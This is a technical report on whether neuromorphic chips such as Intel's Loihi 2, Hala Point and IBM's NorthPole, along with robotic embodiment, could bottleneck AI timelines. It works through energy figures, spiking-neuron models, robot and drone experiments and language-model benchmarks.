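# Neuromorphic hardware and robotic embodiment as possible bottlenecks for advanced AI, and their effect on timelines

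## What would make chips or bodies a bottleneck for advanced AI

Neuromorphic hardware is computing hardware modeled partly on the brain. It usually has memory beside or inside its computing units and runs those units only when a signal arrives. An embodied AI system acts and learns through a body with sensors and motors, normally a robot. Today's most capable AI models mostly use neither. They train and run on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar conventional chips, which do many multiplications in parallel, and they interact with the world mainly through text, images and code.

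A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will exist, usually given as a spread of probabilities over years rather than one date. A bottleneck is an input whose faster or slower arrival changes the date of a milestone if the other inputs stay the same. This is a stricter idea than "something AI will need", and much of the disagreement among forecasters about whether chips or bodies matter comes from confusing the two.

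### What it costs to move a number

A conventional chip keeps its memory and processor apart, typically by millimetres or centimetres (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*). To multiply two numbers, the chip fetches them from memory over wires, multiplies them, and sends the result back. Moving each bit takes energy because it means charging a wire, and longer wires take more.

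Moving data takes a lot of energy in neural networks because they consist mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) gives energy figures for the 7-nanometre generation of chips. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 0.21 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and adding the product to a running sum takes another 0.11. Fetching 64 bits takes 7.5 picojoules from a small memory on the chip and 350 from HBM2, a stacked memory that sits next to the processor. Those 64 bits hold four weights, so fetching each weight from HBM2 takes about 88 picojoules and using it takes 0.32, a ratio of roughly 270 to 1. With the later HBM3e, which takes 3.44 picojoules per bit according to *RPU* (2026), the ratio is still about 170 to 1.

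*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates the energy needed to run a whole model with 7 billion weights. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) requires moving all 14 gigabytes of weights once, which takes 2.24 joules. The preprint assumes 20 picojoules per bit, the figure Lemieux and Overton's table implies for older DDR memory. That is too high for a datacentre GPU. With HBM3e memory, moving the weights would take about 0.4 joules. The arithmetic would take about 0.002 joules.

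These figures describe one user at a time, but large AI services handle many users at once. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) splits the work into two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase often limited by arithmetic, and then writes its answer token by token, a phase limited by memory. Software can ease the memory limit by batching, or handling many users' requests together so that one fetch of a weight serves all of them. With about 170 requests in a batch, fetching a weight would take no more resources per request than using it. However, each conversation also has its own stored context, which batching cannot share and which grows with the conversation's length. Memory bandwidth has also lagged behind arithmetic speed. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed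 of Nvidia's GPUs (on 64-bit numbers) rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

### A neuron that fires

A spiking neural network attacks the problem by sending fewer signals. Its units emit brief pulses at particular times, where an ordinary network passes a number from every unit at every step. The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque put current through a frog's nerve and recorded how long the leg took to twitch. He found that the nerve behaved roughly like a capacitor with a leak:

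τ · dU/dt = −U + R · I

Here U is the voltage across the cell's membrane, measured from its resting level, I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the leak, and τ sets how fast the charge drains away. In a typical neuron, τ is around 10 milliseconds, according to *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a chapter of the textbook Neuronal Dynamics. Input raises U, and the leak brings it back down. If U crosses a threshold θ, the neuron fires a spike and U drops.

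Software does the same thing in steps. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) gives the rule as

U[t] = β · U[t−1] + W · X[t] − θ · S[t−1]

where β is the fraction of the voltage that survives each step, X is the input, W its weight, and S is 1 if the neuron fired on the step before and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1, a neuron that starts at zero behaves like this:

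| Step | Input X | Calculation | U | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 | 0.50 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.5 | 0.95 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.855 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.855 + 0.5 | 1.27 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 × 1.27 − 1 | 0.14 | no |

Whether the neuron fires depends on the timing of its inputs. Three inputs close together make it fire, but if one arrived only every seventh step, the voltage would never get past about 0.96, which is too low for the neuron to fire.

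The input is always 0 or 1, so the chip saves energy by reading each weight and adding it, without multiplying. That saving is small, because on Lemieux and Overton's figures reading a 16-bit weight takes about 1.9 picojoules even from on-chip memory, some nine times as much as the multiplication. Most of the gain has to come from keeping the weights close by and from the neurons that do not fire, for which the chip need not fetch any weights. The gain therefore depends on how rarely the neurons fire. If half of them fire at every step and the network needs ten steps to reach an answer, the chip reads each weight five times on average, where a conventional chip would read it once.

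### Multiplying inside the memory

In-memory computing goes further and leaves the weights in place. In a simple example, a grid has two horizontal wires (rows) and two vertical wires (columns), with a device at each crossing whose conductance, the ease with which current flows through it, represents a weight. The devices on the first row have conductances of 1 and 3 microsiemens, and those on the second row have 2 and 4. The inputs are voltages, 0.1 volts on the first row and 0.2 on the second.

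Ohm's law says that the current through each device equals its conductance times the voltage, so each device performs a multiplication. Kirchhoff's current law says that currents flowing into the same wire add up, so each column performs an addition:

first column: 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5 microamps

second column: 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.1 microamps

The grid has multiplied a list of inputs by a table of weights, the main operation in a neural network, without moving any weights. A bigger grid does more of this multiplication in the same single step. IBM Research has built a chip with 64 grids of 256 by 256 cells, or about 4.2 million cells in all, which is far too few for 7 billion weights.

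Because the rest of the computer is digital, converters at the edges of the grid have to turn numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers. According to *LIMO* (2025), the output converters take up a dominant share of the surrounding circuits' area and power. Designers often share one converter among many columns, which saves silicon but slows reading. Conductances cannot be negative, so a negative weight needs a second device and a subtraction. Devices also vary and do not always take the exact value intended, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their part of *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. Katti and colleagues therefore put such chips further from the market than digital neuromorphic designs like Intel's Loihi 2, which keep ordinary memory in small blocks next to the computing units.

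Brain-like chips also have to compete with conventional chips, which are improving. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) list real advantages of brain-like chips, such as sparse signals and memory tied closely to computation. They concede that ordinary top-down engineering could achieve the same optimizations, but they think copying evolution will be quicker. Lemieux and Overton describe how AI chips went from 32-bit numbers down to 4-bit ones, which cuts the data per weight nearly eightfold. Ma and Patterson want to put processors very near the memory but on a separate piece of silicon. For large language models in datacentres, they prefer this to computing within the memory chip, where software would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact.

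### Three claims about bodies

"AI needs a body" can mean at least three things, and they have quite different consequences for a forecast.

The claim that bodies are a bottleneck can mean that intelligence requires a body, so a system that has never pushed, grasped or dropped anything cannot be intelligent, however much text it has trained on. If this is a claim about what AI can do, then all advanced AI, including AI for desk work, has to wait for robots. A system without a body that could do all kinds of skilled desk work would refute it. Sometimes the claim is only about whether such a system really understands what it is doing. That question may be important, but its answer would not change when AI gains any capability.

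It can also mean that a body supplies training data that cannot be had otherwise, such as how hard to press on a stiff screw, which people don't write down. This might be true for some skills, and it looks much more plausible for plumbing than for tax law. Even where it is true, developers would need robots to collect data, which could take far fewer machines than putting robots to work across an economy. They would also look for substitutes, such as simulation, video, or teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records.

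The claim that AI needs a body can also mean only that physical work requires robots once people stop doing it themselves. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it doesn't imply any limit on an AI's intelligence. An AI could know everything a surgeon knows and still have no way to hold the scalpel. Clumsy robots are evidence about physical work, so it is a mistake to conclude from them that AI is far from matching people at mental work.

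### Milestones and the test

Whether chips or bodies are a bottleneck therefore depends on which milestone they might delay. The cognitive milestone is AI that matches skilled people at work done on a computer. The physical milestone adds robots that can do most manual work at a competitive cost, so a robot that cleans a hotel room for a thousand dollars does not count. The self-sufficiency milestone is AI and machines that can maintain and expand their own chips, power and factories without human labour. It is narrower than the physical milestone because it does not require robots for services such as hairdressing, but it is also more demanding because a single missing step anywhere between the mine and the chip factory would prevent it.

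To test for a bottleneck, change the date of one input, leave the others alone, and see whether the milestone moves. Let T_mind be the year in which good enough AI exists and T_body the year in which good enough robots exist in sufficient numbers. If the physical milestone needs both, it arrives with the later of the two:

T = max(T_mind, T_body)

Take 2030 for the mind and 2036 for the body, purely as an illustration.

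| Change | T_mind | T_body | Physical milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Better chips speed up the mind | 2027 | 2036 | 2036 |
| A chip shortage slows the mind | 2034 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Robots improve faster | 2030 | 2033 | 2033 |
| Robots improve much faster | 2030 | 2028 | 2030 |

Better chips bring the cognitive milestone forward by three years here but don't change the date of the physical milestone, which still requires the mind but also needs a body that arrives six years later. In the last row, the body arrives eight years earlier, but the physical milestone moves forward by only six years because the mind is then the bottleneck.

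Neuromorphic chips might also bring T_body forward. Katti and colleagues think they suit robots and other small, low-power devices much better than datacentres, at least for now. But a robot also needs hands, reliability and a factory to build it, and T_body is the date when the last requirement is met, so a better onboard chip helps only if onboard computing was the last thing missing.

This result is weaker when the dates are uncertain, as they are in any realistic timeline. If the body still arrives in 2036, but the mind has a three-in-four chance of arriving in 2030 and a one-in-four chance of arriving in 2040, the physical milestone falls in 2037 on average. Chips that bring the mind forward by three years in either case move that average nine months earlier, entirely because of the case in which the mind would otherwise have arrived in 2040, after the body.

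The answer changes more if one input can substitute for another. Perhaps a much better AI could do with clumsy hands what an ordinary AI can do only with excellent hands. Suppose the clumsy hands exist by 2031 and the much better AI by 2033. The physical milestone would then be reached in 2033, rather than in 2036 with an ordinary AI and excellent hands. If better chips bring the much better AI forward to 2030, the milestone moves to 2031, when the clumsy hands are ready. Substitution can also make an input matter less. If GPUs will provide enough computing for the mind by 2030 and brain-like chips would do so by 2034, getting the brain-like chips two years sooner doesn't bring the date forward.

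Finally, AI that arrives first may speed up work on whatever is still missing. In the original example, six years of work on robots remain in 2030. If AI then doubles the pace, the work takes three years and the physical milestone comes in 2033. If better chips bring the mind forward to 2027, nine years of work remain at that point, AI halves them to four and a half, and the milestone comes in the middle of 2031. In general, if AI multiplies the pace by k, each year gained on the mind brings the physical milestone forward by 1 − 1/k years, which is zero at k = 1, six months at k = 2 and nine months at k = 4. This assumes AI can speed up all of the work, which seems unlikely because some of it is physical, such as pouring concrete and running machines until they break. If two of the six years go on construction and testing that AI cannot shorten, the robots cannot arrive before 2032, even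 if AI does everything else instantly in 2030.

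## Intel's Loihi 2 and Hala Point: what spiking chips do well

Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic research chip that Intel introduced in 2021. It is fully digital, although Intel's engineers knew that analog circuits could save more energy. *The Intel Neuromorphic DNS Challenge* (2023) explains that analog circuits are harder and slower to develop, and that the engineers wanted to try many designs quickly first. Each chip has 128 cores, with room for about a million neurons and 120 million synapses (the weighted connections between neurons), according to *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026).

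### A spike's route through the chip

When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message to the cores that hold the neurons it connects to. The message travels along a grid of links, first horizontally and then vertically, as Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, describe. The receiving core then looks up a list of weights, one for each of its neurons that the sender connects to. It adds each weight to that neuron's running total, which stays in the core's own memory until the next timestep. Orchard, Frady and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2*, give the basic update that follows. Each neuron has a current u and a voltage v:

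u[t] = λ_u · u[t−1] + a[t]

v[t] = λ_v · v[t−1] + u[t]

Here a is the sum of the incoming weights, and λ_u and λ_v are the fractions of the current and voltage that carry over to the next step. When the neuron fires, v resets to zero and the core sends out new messages.

Suppose λ_u is 0.5, λ_v is 0.9, the threshold is 64, and one spike arrives through a weight of 40. The voltage rises to 40, then 56, then 60.4, and then falls, so the neuron never fires. If a second spike arrives one step after the first, the voltage reaches 96 on that step and the neuron fires. The current makes the effect of each spike build up over a few steps, which the simpler neuron in the previous section could not do.

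Spikes on the first Loihi were all or nothing, but a spike on Loihi 2 can carry an integer of up to 24 bits, which the receiving core multiplies by the weight, according to *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023). This has little to do with biology, but it lets engineers convert an ordinary trained network into one whose units send only changes in their output that exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a unit whose output goes from 0.50 to 0.52 sends nothing, and one whose output goes from 0.50 to 0.70 sends the difference.

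All the cores wait for one another at the end of a timestep, so each step takes as long as its slowest part. In Timcheck and colleagues' model, that is either the work on the busiest core or the traffic on the busiest link. The model's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the times they measured on the chip. Local memory removes most of the traffic in weights, but spikes still have to travel between cores. They also found that if engineers lay out a network layer as a plain rectangle of cores, the running time grows faster than the layer does, because messages pile up on the same links.

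### Energy and learning

The chip doesn't fetch weights for silent neurons, so its energy use should rise and fall with its activity. The first Loihi used about 15 picojoules to apply one weight to one spike, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). At the chip's normal top speed of 30 billion of these synaptic operations a second, that comes to 0.45 watts.

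In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2023) measured how a chip's energy use varies with its activity. They ran a drone's vision network on first-generation Loihi chips, using recordings from a camera whose pixels send a signal, called an event, only when brightness changes. When the camera moved slowly, the network received about 29 events per inference (one pass from input to answer) and used 7 microjoules above idle. When the camera moved fast, the network received 187 events and used 27 microjoules.

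The board's total power was about 0.95 watts in both cases, though, of which 0.90 was leakage, which flows whether or not any neuron fires. The busy inferences took more energy mainly because they took six times as long. A quiet input therefore saves a lot of energy if the chip can use the spare time for other work or switch off, and much less if it stays idle with the power on.

Loihi chips can also change their own weights while they run, but only by local rules. The change in a connection's weight can depend on the recent firing of the two neurons it joins, plus an extra signal such as a reward. A common rule strengthens a connection if the sender fires just before the receiver and weakens it if the sender fires just after. Loihi 2 also lets the receiving neuron compute the extra signal.

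Large networks are usually trained with backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each weight in every layer contributed to it. This takes information from all over the network, which local rules don't use. Katti and colleagues note that most neuromorphic processors therefore run networks trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware. Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* that a spiking network takes roughly ten times as long to train as an ordinary one with the same architecture.

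On-chip learning looks more useful for small corrections after training. At a World Robot Conference panel, Xu Ningyi, who runs a chip company, said that robots from the same production batch have slightly different joints, and that a one-millimetre error can spoil a movement (魏, 2026, *WRC2026*). A robot that adjusts a few weights while it works could correct for these differences.

### Hala Point and a decade of neuron counts

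In 2024 Intel put 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a case the size of a microwave oven and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Intel (2024) describes the machine, Hala Point, as a research prototype with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses that draws at most 2,600 watts. Its cores can exchange 3.5 petabytes a second in total, but only 5 terabytes a second can pass between chips, 700 times less. A network spread over many chips therefore has to send few messages between them.

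Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) at Zhejiang University in China try to get around this in *DarwinWafer*. They mounted 64 Darwin3 chips on a single silicon wafer, which gives much denser connections than a circuit board. The wafer draws about 100 watts.

The table compares these machines with two earlier chips, IBM's TrueNorth and the first Loihi. Hala Point's energy figure is its maximum power divided by the 380 trillion synapses it can process each second.

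| System | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per chip | Energy per synaptic operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 1 million | 256 million | 256 million | 2.5 pJ |
| Loihi | 2018 | 131,000 | 130 million | 130 million | 15 pJ |
| Hala Point | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 million | 6.8 pJ |
| DarwinWafer | 2025 | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 100 million | 4.9 pJ |

From TrueNorth to Hala Point, the number of neurons in the largest of these systems rose more than a thousandfold in ten years. Sandia's earlier Intel system, Pohoiki Springs, had 50 million neurons, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*. Hala Point replaced it three years later with 23 times as many. But much of this growth came from using more chips. A Loihi 2 chip has about as many neurons as TrueNorth had in 2014, and fewer than half as many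 synapses.

Loihi 2 is also much smaller than IBM's TrueNorth, at 31 square millimetres against 430, and fits about 6.5 times as many synapses into the same area. That is progress, though slow for seven years and a move from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre technology. Energy per synaptic operation has not fallen steadily, although an operation does not involve the same amount of work on every chip. For instance, Loihi 2 multiplies weights by whole numbers, while the first Loihi handled only all-or-nothing spikes.

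Loihi 2 came three years after Loihi and was five years old by late 2026. Intel's research page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, still presented Loihi 2 as the current generation in July 2026 and listed no successor. SpiNNcloud Systems, meanwhile, sells SpiNNaker2, a digital neuromorphic chip that performs 4.6 trillion operations a second on 0.72 watts, according to Katti and colleagues.

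Neuron counts are a poor measure of what any of these machines can do. A network stores what it has learned in the weights of its synapses, and Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with around 10,000 in the human brain, by Zhu and colleagues' rounded figures. Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to an owl's brain, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to make it do what an owl's brain does. DarwinWafer has run a simulated mouse brain on 32 of its chips, but the team judged the simulation by how well its connectivity matched a real mouse brain's (a correlation of 0.645), not by anything it could do.

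A network may not fit on one Loihi 2 chip even if its neurons alone would. The robot controller in *The More the Merrier* (Eames, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) has about 30,000 neurons, which should fit on four cores. It took 250 to 300 cores on two or three chips because the synapses needed the space.

Brad Aimone, a researcher at Sandia, thinks that small tests understate the technology's advantage, which will show best at the scale of real brains. He may be right, but to show it, a machine like Hala Point would have to beat a conventional computer at a useful task, and having a billion neurons doesn't guarantee that.

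### 117 chips against one GPU

In Katti and colleagues' comparison, Loihi 2 performs 33.9 trillion operations a second (TOPS) on 2.26 watts, and Nvidia's H100 GPU performs 3,958 TOPS on 700 watts. Matching the H100's throughput would take about 117 Loihi 2 chips (3,958 ÷ 33.9), which together would draw about 264 watts, a little over a third of the GPU's power.

However, the figure of 33.9 TOPS per chip seems to be calculated rather than measured. Dividing Hala Point's maximum power by its 1,152 chips gives 2.26 watts per chip, and multiplying that by 15 TOPS per watt, the best efficiency Intel reports, gives 33.9. Intel's peak for the whole machine is 20,000 TOPS, or 17.4 per chip. At that rate, matching the H100 would take 228 chips and about 515 watts, which would remove most of the advantage.

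Intel measured the 15 TOPS per watt under very favourable conditions. Its engineers removed 90% of a network's weights, fed it random noise, and had only 10% of the neurons active. The 20,000 TOPS figure is also more than 50 times the number of synapses Hala Point can process per second, probably because it includes all the operations that a conventional chip would perform and Hala Point skips. Counting them is fair if the task doesn't need them, but many networks would lose accuracy if developers removed 90% of their weights.

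Memory is a bigger problem. The 117 chips would hold about 14 billion synapses, while the H100's 80 gigabytes can hold 80 billion 8-bit weights. Storing that many would take about 670 Loihi 2 chips, which would draw about 1,500 watts, more than twice the GPU's power.

The H100 dates from 2022, so a chip that beats it would not necessarily beat the GPUs of 2026. Researchers have put a language model on Loihi 2, as in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), but the best-measured successes are much smaller networks that process sensor signals and control motors.

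### Drones and robot arms

*Neuromorphic control for optic-flow-based landings of MAVs using the Loihi processor* (2020) described the first drone with a Loihi chip in its control loop. The drone landed itself using a network of 35 neurons that controlled only its vertical movement. *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip* (2021) described a drone on a test bench that turned to follow a rotating horizon. Loihi updated its estimate of the horizon's angle 20,000 times a second, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary processor, and the drone followed fast rotations more accurately with Loihi. But most of the extra speed was wasted because the bottleneck was the drone's body, whose motors took 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond.

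Paredes-Vallés and colleagues then used a spiking network for both vision and a simple form of control. Their quadrotor weighed a kilogram and carried two Loihi chips and a downward-facing event camera. To save space on the chips, they used only a patch of 16 by 16 pixels from each corner of the image. Four copies of a 7,200-neuron network each estimated the floor's apparent motion in one corner, and a single layer converted the four estimates into commands for thrust and tilt.

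The researchers trained the vision part on 25 minutes of recorded flight and evolved the control part in a simulator. The drone then hovered, landed and flew sideways without retraining, running about 200 inferences a second. It could not reach the highest sideways speeds they commanded, and the vision part failed in near darkness. The method assumes a flat floor on which nothing moves.

Each inference took 27 microjoules on Loihi at the fastest motion. A Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer, used about 76,500, or 2,800 times as much, but both figures leave out idle power. With idle power included, Loihi used about 3.5 millijoules and the Jetson used 120, or 35 times as much. This ratio understates Loihi's advantage, because the test board had 32 chips and the drone needed only two. If the idle power divides evenly among the chips, the Jetson used about 500 times as much energy as two of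 them would.

The comparison also puts the Jetson at a disadvantage, because it had to imitate a spiking network in software. The researchers point out that an ordinary network would run more efficiently on it. An ordinary network would also be more accurate, since the spiking network's error was 50% higher than that of the best ordinary network they tried. The Jetson drew only 3 watts, so that is the most a better chip could have saved on this drone. The saving would matter far more on drones of less than 30 grams, which the researchers are aiming for.

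In December 2025, Stewart and colleagues also found that energy use fell at the expense of accuracy, using a simulated Astrobee, a free-flying robot from the International Space Station. They trained an ordinary network and converted it into one that sends only changes.

| Average over ten random manoeuvres | Loihi 2 | Desktop GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per inference | 0.013 J | 0.217 J |
| Time per inference | 4.3 ms | 4.9 ms |
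| Final position error | 0.40 m | 0.06 m |
| Final orientation error | 9.1° | 0.6° |

Loihi 2 used a seventeenth of the energy the GPU did, but the robot ended up nearly seven times as far from its goal. Even on a straight half-metre move, it finished 20 centimetres off, compared with 2 for the GPU. The researchers suspect that small errors from rounding and spike encoding add up, and they think better training could reduce them. The GPU was also a weak baseline for energy use. The network has only about 5,000 weights, and the team chose a large desktop card because the simulator required one. An ordinary embedded processor would be a better comparison, since one had already run an earlier version of the controller on the real robot in space.

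Eames and colleagues built a more ambitious controller in 2026. It finds the right socket among four, keeps a record of which ones it has already rejected, and guides a robot arm to plug in a connector. Earlier spiking robots mostly ran a single network and left the sequence of steps to a conventional computer, but here spiking neurons handle that too. On Loihi 2 the whole controller drew 0.88 watts and took 88 milliseconds per step. The team guesses that a GPU version would need tens of watts, but nobody has built one.

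Those measurements used recorded camera data with no arm attached. With software imitating the chip, a simulated arm reached the right socket in 68% of 250 trials. A real arm, tested with only the main parts of the controller, inserted the plug 70% of the time and took about a minute per attempt. Systems without a neuromorphic chip have guided arms to a target almost every time.

Much of the difficulty was getting data on and off the chip. The team had to shrink the camera image from 640 by 480 pixels to 80 by 80. At that resolution the system could not determine the angle of a socket, so they fixed the angles in advance. The controller had 104 parameters, and they had to tune much of it by trial and error. The same program could still behave slightly differently from run to run, because the compiler divided it among the cores differently and shifted the timing of the spikes.

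Sometimes the chip is not on the robot. In *S2Act* (2026), a first-generation Loihi in a ground station controls small wheeled robots playing capture the flag, while an external motion-capture system tracks the robots.

Conventional processors already do tasks like these on a few watts. A delay in neuromorphic chips would mainly hold up robots too small to carry such a processor, and few of the robots doing most of the world's manual work will be that small. The case for neuromorphic chips is stronger for sensors that must stay on all the time. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, Li Zhaoshi of the chipmaker MetaX gave the example of touch sensors, whose readings don't change most of the time but still keep a conventional processor busy.

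According to 魏, Yang Yuxin of Black Sesame, another chipmaker, told the same panel that brain-like chips might reach an acceptable price and performance in three to five years. Yang said fuller commercial use could take five to eight years because the software will take longer. Li expects these chips to take over sensing and quick reactions in robots, and conventional digital chips to keep doing the slower reasoning.

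## Running language models on brain-inspired chips

Language models suit Loihi 2 much less well than small networks that process sensor signals, because generating each token uses a large share of the model's weights, even when little in the conversation is new. Several teams have still tried to run language models on brain-inspired chips or to redesign the models to run cheaply on them. None of these teams trained a model on such a chip, so any savings they found would lower the cost of running AI and help with training only indirectly.

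### A model without multiplication

In early 2025, researchers from Intel and two universities put a language model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. The model, described in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, does no matrix multiplication, which takes up most of an ordinary model's computing. Its weights are −1, 0 or +1 (times a shared scaling factor), so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip each input.

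The design also does without attention, the step in which a standard language model, or transformer, looks back over all the earlier tokens. Instead, each unit keeps a running memory h, which it updates at every token:

h[t] = f[t] · h[t−1] + (1 − f[t]) · c[t]

Here c is the new information, and f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. If f is 0.9, the unit keeps 90% of its memory and takes 10% from the new token. The unit is similar to a leaky neuron, except that the network sets a new leak for each token. The memory doesn't grow with the text, so it can stay inside the chip's cores.

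When generating text, the Loihi 2 system produced 41.5 tokens a second and used 0.405 joules per token. Two transformers of similar size on Nvidia's small Jetson Orin Nano computer produced 13 to 15 tokens a second at 0.7 to 1.2 joules per token. The team measured these figures on real hardware but left out the layers that convert between words and the model's internal numbers, which would take about seven more chips. Extrapolating from a single chip, they had expected 0.059 joules per token, about a seventh of what the 24 chips used. They hope to close that gap with further work.

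Rounding the model's numbers to suit the chip did not reduce its accuracy when the team tested it on a GPU, but that accuracy was already low. The model averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33%. Qwen2-500M, a transformer with 35% more weights, averaged 51.1%.

The team also compared Loihi 2 with an H100 running the same model. The GPU generated only 13.4 tokens a second and used about 10 joules for each, but this is a poor measure of what an H100 can do. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues at IBM, 2024) reports 406 tokens a second from an H100 with a model eight times the size. In the Loihi comparison, the GPU was probably waiting for its software most of the time.

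In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) retrained the 370-million-weight model so that weak signals count as zero, to make better use of Loihi 2's ability to skip silent neurons. This removed 80% of the model's arithmetic and lowered its average score on four benchmarks from 41.9% to 39.7%. They projected from the 2025 measurements that the new model would write 224 tokens a second on the chip, using 0.075 joules per token, but they did not run it there.

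The headline figure of 37 times the Jetson's speed is for reading a 500-token prompt. With an 8,000-token prompt, the projected advantage falls to sixfold, because a GPU becomes more efficient when it can process many tokens together.

### Many users on one GPU

Serving many users at once helps a GPU in the same way, and IBM's results show how much. Like the brain, IBM's NorthPole chip keeps its memory beside its computing units, but it does ordinary arithmetic and sends no spikes. Appuswamy and colleagues spread a model with 3 billion weights over 16 chips. Fourteen held one layer each, and the other two held the output layer. All the weights stayed on the chips, which passed only a short list of numbers from one layer to the next.

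| Chip | Users at once | Time per token for each user | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 |
| L4 | 1 | 9.3 ms | 1.5 |
| L4 | 64 | 46 ms | 19 |
| NorthPole (16 chips) | 28 | 1.0 ms | 42 |

IBM's paper leads with a 73-fold advantage in energy efficiency for NorthPole serving 28 users over an H100 serving one. The advantage over an L4, a low-power Nvidia GPU, serving 64 users is only 2.2-fold. IBM measured NorthPole's power but used a single fixed power figure for each GPU, which may somewhat understate the GPUs' efficiency.

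The energy a GPU spends on a token has roughly two parts:

energy per token = F / B + c

F is the energy that all B users share, mostly for fetching the weights, and c is the energy each user adds through their own arithmetic and stored context. The two L4 measurements fit F = 0.62 joules and c = 0.042 joules. The L4 then uses 0.67 joules per token with one user, 0.12 with eight users, and 0.052 with 64. Adding more users could not bring the energy per token below 0.042 joules, while NorthPole used 0.024.

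NorthPole therefore has a modest advantage even over a busy GPU. It achieved this with 12-nanometre technology against the L4's 5-nanometre, but it also benefited from using mostly 4-bit numbers where the GPUs used 16-bit signals. Its clearest advantage is speed, since each user gets tokens 47 times as fast as from an L4 serving 64 users. That could matter a lot for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

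A robot usually runs a model only for its own use, so it can't batch requests, and it is fair to compare Loihi 2 with a Jetson serving one user. In a datacentre, Loihi 2 should be compared with a GPU serving many users at once. The L4 serving 64 users uses about an eighth as much energy per token as Loihi 2, while running a model eight times as large.

In late 2025, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on 84 NorthPole cards (*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*). After up to two weeks of further training on eight H100s, the compressed model scored 56.8% across 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for the original. The system, including its six servers, drew 10 kilowatts and generated about 9,600 tokens a second for 28 users, or roughly one joule per token. The cards alone, at 50 watts each, used 0.44 joules per token, still 19 times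 as much as for the 3-billion-weight model.

Part of the reason must be that the larger model forms a pipeline of about 80 stages. Since each user's next token depends on the last one, 28 users can keep at most 28 stages busy while the model generates text. The system can't serve more users because their conversations also have to fit in the chips' memory. When the team doubled the length of each conversation, the number of users fell to 14.

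### A spike has no useful slope

NorthPole can run models that developers trained in the usual way, but spiking networks are harder to train. Backpropagation traces an error back to a weight by multiplying the slopes of all the steps in between. A step's slope is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. A spiking neuron's slope is zero except exactly at its firing threshold, where the output jumps and the slope is infinite. For example, if the threshold is 1 and the neuron's voltage is 0.95, raising the voltage to 0.96 still produces no spike, so the output doesn't change. One zero makes the whole product zero, so training can't take into account that the neuron was close to firing.

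The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The neuron still fires or stays silent as before, but when backpropagation works backwards, it uses a smooth slope in place of the real one. Richter and colleagues do this for the threshold in their language model. Signals between −Δ and Δ become zero, and those outside move towards zero by Δ. For the slope, they use

slope = σ(20 · (|x| − Δ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

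With Δ = 0.5, this gives:

| Signal x | Output | True slope | Substitute slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.88 |

Training now has a usable slope to follow for the signal at 0.45, but almost none for the one at 0.30. However, these slopes are somewhat wrong.

Surrogate gradients leave some training problems unsolved. A spiking neuron's voltage depends on its voltage one step earlier, so a GPU has to work through the steps in order, whereas large-scale training relies on parallel computation. A fixed firing threshold can also leave many neurons permanently silent or firing too much. A survey of neuroscience and AI by Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) lists combining spikes with large pretrained models first among four critical challenges.

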